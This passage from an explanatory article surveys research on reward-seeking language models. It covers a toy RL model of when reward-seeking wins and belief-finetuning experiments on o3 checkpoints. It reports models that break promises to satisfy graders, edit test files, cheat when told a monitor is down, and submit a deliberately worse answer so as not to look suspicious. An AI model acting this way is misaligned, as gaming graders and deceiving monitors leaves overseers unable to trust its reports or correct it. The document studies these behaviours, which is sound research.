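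One relative is a model in which each action aims only at its own return. The return of an action at time $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Basic policy-gradient methods strengthen each action in proportion to its return. When a language model gets one undiscounted score at the end of an answer, every action has the same return, so a model that seeks return behaves like one that seeks reward on the episode. Their behavior can differ when developers score steps individually, or when the algorithm limits how far it changes each action's probability in one update. The difference may matter for safety, because a single action is far too little for a model to take over with, and a model that cares only about its current action's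 return may find it harder to cooperate with itself across actions.

Another AI similar to a reward-seeker is the influence-seeker, which wants influence after deployment and will give up reward to get it. In one of Carlsmith's honest tests, an influence-seeker would turn down the reward for openly bad behaviour to protect its chance of deployment. The main difference from a typical schemer is that it cares about surviving the current round of selection rather than about power decades later. If developers keep retraining models that fail such tests, they may remove the reward-seekers and be left with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to find. Mallen thinks influence-seeking could also arise directly from RL, for instance in a schemer that has lost track of why it wanted influence.

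### A toy model of when reward-seeking wins

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, turns the argument about varied training into equations. It sorts a model's answers in training into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If $p$ is the chance of reward-seeking reasoning, $r$ the average score with it and $s$ the average score without it, the expected reward is

$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,s$$

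This is the mixture formula with two policies, except that the policies can now improve. The post calls $s$ the local skill, meaning habits that work in one training environment and may not carry over to others. Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid function of its own parameter, which keeps it between 0 and 1. With equal learning rates, training pushes on the three parameters with these strengths:

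$$\text{on } p:\; p(1-p)(r-s) \qquad \text{on } r:\; p\,r(1-r) \qquad \text{on } s:\; (1-p)\,s(1-s)$$

Training makes reward-seeking reasoning more common only while that reasoning scores better than task-specific skills. Meanwhile, the model gets better at whichever approach it uses more.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let $p$ = 0.01, $r$ = 0.6 and $s$ = 0.4. The expected reward is 0.402. The first push on $p$ is 0.00198, and the first push on $s$ is 0.2376, which is 120 times as large. Reward-seeking scores better, but it is so rare that the model improves its ordinary habits much faster. By the time $s$ has risen to match $r$, $p$ has barely changed.

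Now let the model train on 120 identical environments at once. If reward-seeking reasoning transfers perfectly between them and nothing else transfers, the 120 small pushes on $p$ add up and equal the push on $s$ in each environment. Solving the equations forward shows that even this is not enough, unless the skill of scoring well by such reasoning transfers too:

| Environments | What transfers | First push on $p$ | First push on $r$ | First push on $s$ | What happens |
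|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.00198 | 0.0024 | 0.2376 | $p$ peaks at about 1.003%, then falls |
| 120 | The reasoning | 0.2376 | 0.0024 | 0.2376 | $p$ peaks at about 1.65%, then falls |
| 120 | The reasoning and the skill | 0.2376 | 0.288 | 0.2376 | Reward-seeking takes over |

The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments for which reward-seeking reasoning ends up above a chosen frequency after training. It is therefore different from the number of environments that equalizes the first pushes. In the post's simulations, critical diversity was higher when the reasoning was rarer at the start, and the relation was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The same pattern appeared when the environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking scored better on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

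The conclusion depends mostly on those two conditions, which the post assumes. The post also assumes that every answer falls into one class or the other, that the effects of transfer between environments add together, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is thinking about reward. The last assumption is probably false, because a model that seeks reward on programming tasks still has to know how to program. The post notes that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

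One commenter wanted the model to include the resources each kind of skill requires. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, it may achieve a high score with fewer resources, and an AI could converge on it however rare it was at first. But if an AI must learn the local skill anyway, reasoning about reward takes extra resources, and training may remove it. The same commenter pointed out that other skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer well. Varied training might produce an AI that is good at arithmetic, planning and reading instructions, and that gains little by also thinking about its score.

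Reward-seeking needs an advantage that these other general skills don't provide. The most likely source is scoring that differs from what the instructions ask for. Højmark and colleagues note that copies of several frontier models saved partway through training reason about what the grader wants without special prompting. *Physics of RL* proposes testing whether the toy model explains this by building small language models in which researchers can set the score advantage of such reasoning and how often it occurs at the start, then measure how well it transfers.

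## What experiments show so far

As long as graders reward what developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intent behave the same way. Carlsmith's honest tests would separate them only if the model believed the offer of reward, and Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples of models that saw through similar set-ups. GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the grader's preference and the users' was a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted. Another model also sided with the users, but for a reward-seeker's reason, because it thought graders would reward that.

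### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs through synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of memos, news articles and papers set in a world where some claim is true, and researchers train the model under study to predict this text. Afterwards, the trained model tends to treat the claim as true. The documents in this experiment described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

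Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* why instilling one belief in a model is not enough to show that it seeks reward. Suppose the documents used to instill the belief describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, to explicit loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the documents may just have made it more likely to think of them. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and complied. In those trials, behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

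The solution was to finetune two copies of the model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and a rival authority $D$ prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's code has the feature, then

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the rival. For many results, Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds instead, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. The features were deliberately trivial: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or stops at them.

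To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. For example, when they set the grader against the user on comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version showed a gap of 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it had learned its role poorly, and that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they altered it. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of any single gap hard to interpret. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable, because a bias in the documents would affect every version.

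### Grader-following during o3's training

The main results concern o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from an RL run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each, covering every feature and every pair of authorities in both directions.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems, but some pairings showed no clear rise on a set of realistic programming exercises and another that mixed code with moral dilemmas.

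Højmark and colleagues then ran the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In a test called Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its programming task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

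| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 70 in the late one. A second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

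The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that they taught it to lie. The large change was in the other copy, which almost stopped breaking promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises to well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints more honest in general. The late checkpoint could evidently keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

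The transcripts are more vivid, but they are weaker evidence because Højmark and colleagues cherry-picked them. In one, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and stray metadata shows that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and returns 4. Here, unlike in the coding-style tests, the model goes against the user's request in order to get the reward.

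Højmark and colleagues also measured how common this behavior was on evaluations designed to elicit it. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The checkpoints differed by only a few percentage points, so these evaluations show little of the growth found with the finetuning method. One possible reason is that models respond differently when they can tell they are being tested.

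### From cheating on tests to pleasing graders

A model can learn to cheat on unit tests without caring about graders in general. To test whether models that cheat also care about graders, Højmark and colleagues used two models from Redwood Research, versions of gpt-oss-120b and of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Redwood had trained both by RL on coding tasks that rewarded only passing the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files.

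On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops was 86 points for Redwood's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. These increases would be unexpected if the models had learned only a habit. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's earlier impression that it became reward-seeking faster.

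The documents never mentioned editing tests, so this is some evidence for the transfer that *Physics of RL* assumes in its toy model. But the experiment made its comparison with the original models, not with a version that had received the same RL on tests it couldn't edit. It therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from cheating and how much from further training on scored code.

### What the method cannot tell

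A model that seeks reward on the episode and a schemer would both follow the grader in these experiments, so the gap doesn't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues did not test o3 after safety training, so their figures do not describe the released model.

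Finetuning can also change more than a model's beliefs. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic documents often damaged a model's reasoning on alignment tests while barely affecting its scores on capability tests. An extra training step reduced the damage. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare their models on unrelated tasks before and after finetuning. Such side effects would not easily explain why the late o3 checkpoint responded in opposite ways to opposite documents, but they might affect the size of the gap between those responses.

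Haroen and colleagues also provide evidence that finetuning can convince a model of something that a prompt may not. They instructed DeepSeek V3.1 to maximise its test score but to cheat only when nobody was watching, then showed it a notice that the monitor was down. The model accepted the notice in 48% of its responses and cheated in 16%. After training on documents that supported the notice, the model accepted it in 84% of responses and cheated in 58%. It never cheated in 100 attempts with the monitor on. The researchers gave the model its goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether RL would produce such a goal. It does suggest that when a prompt fails to elicit cheating, the model may only have been suspicious.

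### Signs of graders inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in the internal activity of its Claude models, and reports the results in system cards, which it publishes with new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes several cases in which the model speculated about a grader nobody had mentioned. In one, an early checkpoint was preparing a social-media post and listed what the grader "probably checks". In another, the user wanted something scheduled for a date that had already passed. The model wondered whether the grader's clock was set earlier, and did not ask the user what to do.

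Anthropic said that the model at this stage seemed to see itself as "prioritizing the appearance of task success over actual task success". Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model.

A model may also represent a grader without writing about it. To look for this, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of RL episodes and took the model's activations at fifty random points in each. A natural language autoencoder turned the activations into short descriptions, which a second model classified. In around 5% of the episodes, the classifier found grader awareness that the prompt had not suggested and the model had not put into words. It classified the model as adapting its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt mentioned grading.

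Anthropic does not treat either figure as precise. The method can miss grader awareness because it examines only a few points in each episode, and it can misinterpret the activations. The 5% measures how often the model represented a grader, not how often it sought reward, and a model could be aware of a grader while still being interested in the task itself.

The next card provides better evidence that such representations affect behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports experiments on a somewhat different version of that model. Grader awareness was most common, and increased during training, in coding environments where another model judged the work and was at high risk of being gamed. Most of it appeared to be simple recognition that a grader existed.

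Anthropic checked the descriptions with probes, which measure the model's activations along a particular direction. To find one such direction, researchers compared the model's activations on a sentence about an assistant writing code, with and without a statement that the code would be graded. The probes' readings broadly agreed with the autoencoder's.

The researchers then suppressed directions of this kind while the model worked. The model earned less reward for its behaviour and became less likely to flag minor choices as "judgment calls", draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. The suppression had little effect on how the model solved the programming problems.

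So the model's representation of graders helped it score well, though mostly by changing how it presented its work. This effect was weaker evidence of a general motive than the steering result alone might suggest. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the same habits and the reward declined, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must have contributed.

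Anthropic also found little grader awareness in its employees' real coding sessions, and it did not consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment. It had not, however, tried steering the model towards grader awareness to see whether cheating increased. One example from Mythos 5's training suggests why that would be worth doing. A coding agent found the reference solution in a project's history and used it, presenting its choices as ordinary engineering. The autoencoder's description of its activations was of reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not like matching the grader. (Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be hallucinations.)

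### Turner's reply and his prediction

Turner argued in 2025 that nearly everything people call reward hacking is specification gaming, which doesn't show that a model values the score. Højmark and colleagues cite a more recent case. The evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. METR recorded a higher cheating rate for it than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. This case fits Turner's argument, because even a model that cheats this elaborately may only be trying to pass the tests.

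Turner also considers a model's talk of reward ambiguous. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely about doing well, or imitating what AIs say in its training text. It might also want reward as a means to some other goal, or for its own sake. This is a good reason to give the odd-number transcript little weight. The finetuning results are harder to explain as loose language, because they measure what the model does when its beliefs change, but they don't rule out Turner's other three possibilities.

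Turner's main experimental evidence was Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Turner wrote that the model modified the reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues counted 45 of 32,768, and in seven of those the model also tried to hide the change. Even the higher figure is only about one trial in 700, so the discrepancy barely weakens Turner's point. But the experiment tested a much weaker model than today's, and, as Turner acknowledged, a model that rarely rewrites its reward function may still choose other actions for the sake of reward.

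Turner specified what published result would refute his prediction that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimizer:

- Given a clear choice, the model takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard RL, without instructions to maximise reward or finetuning on examples of doing so.
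- The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The o3 results come close to meeting the second condition. Grader-following grew during an ordinary capabilities training run, and the later finetuning taught the model beliefs about the grader but included no examples of obeying it.

They don't meet the first, despite the 87%. By breaking its promise, the model both completed the programming task and satisfied the grader, so it never had to choose between them. The choice between loops and comprehensions didn't require it to abandon a task either. The odd-number case did offer roughly the right choice, but it is one selected transcript. Even on evaluations meant to elicit reward-seeking, the checkpoints tried to satisfy the grader less than half the time.

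The third condition is also unmet in the o3 experiments, where the model mostly tried to meet the grader's apparent criteria rather than tamper with the scoring. Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview came closer to tampering when it gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a task. According to Højmark and colleagues, it then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That is an attempt to deceive a grader, but a single incident cannot establish a reliable preference.

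Redwood's test-editing models may be the closest to a counterexample. They learned through RL to bypass the task and edit the files that determined their scores. It is unclear from Turner's criteria whether editing a test file meets the third condition. Testing the first condition would require another experiment, across many kinds of task, in which the models could either edit the tests or do the work properly for no reward.

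Turner made a second prediction, about whether a reward optimizer would get its motive from RL or from stories about AI. If someone did produce one, he would want to see the result in a model never trained on text about AI, or after researchers had removed the stereotype of the badly behaved AI. He would also accept a credible analysis showing that RL alone was responsible. The o3 and Claude experiments do not separate these causes, because both models had been trained on text about reward and misbehaving AIs before their RL began.
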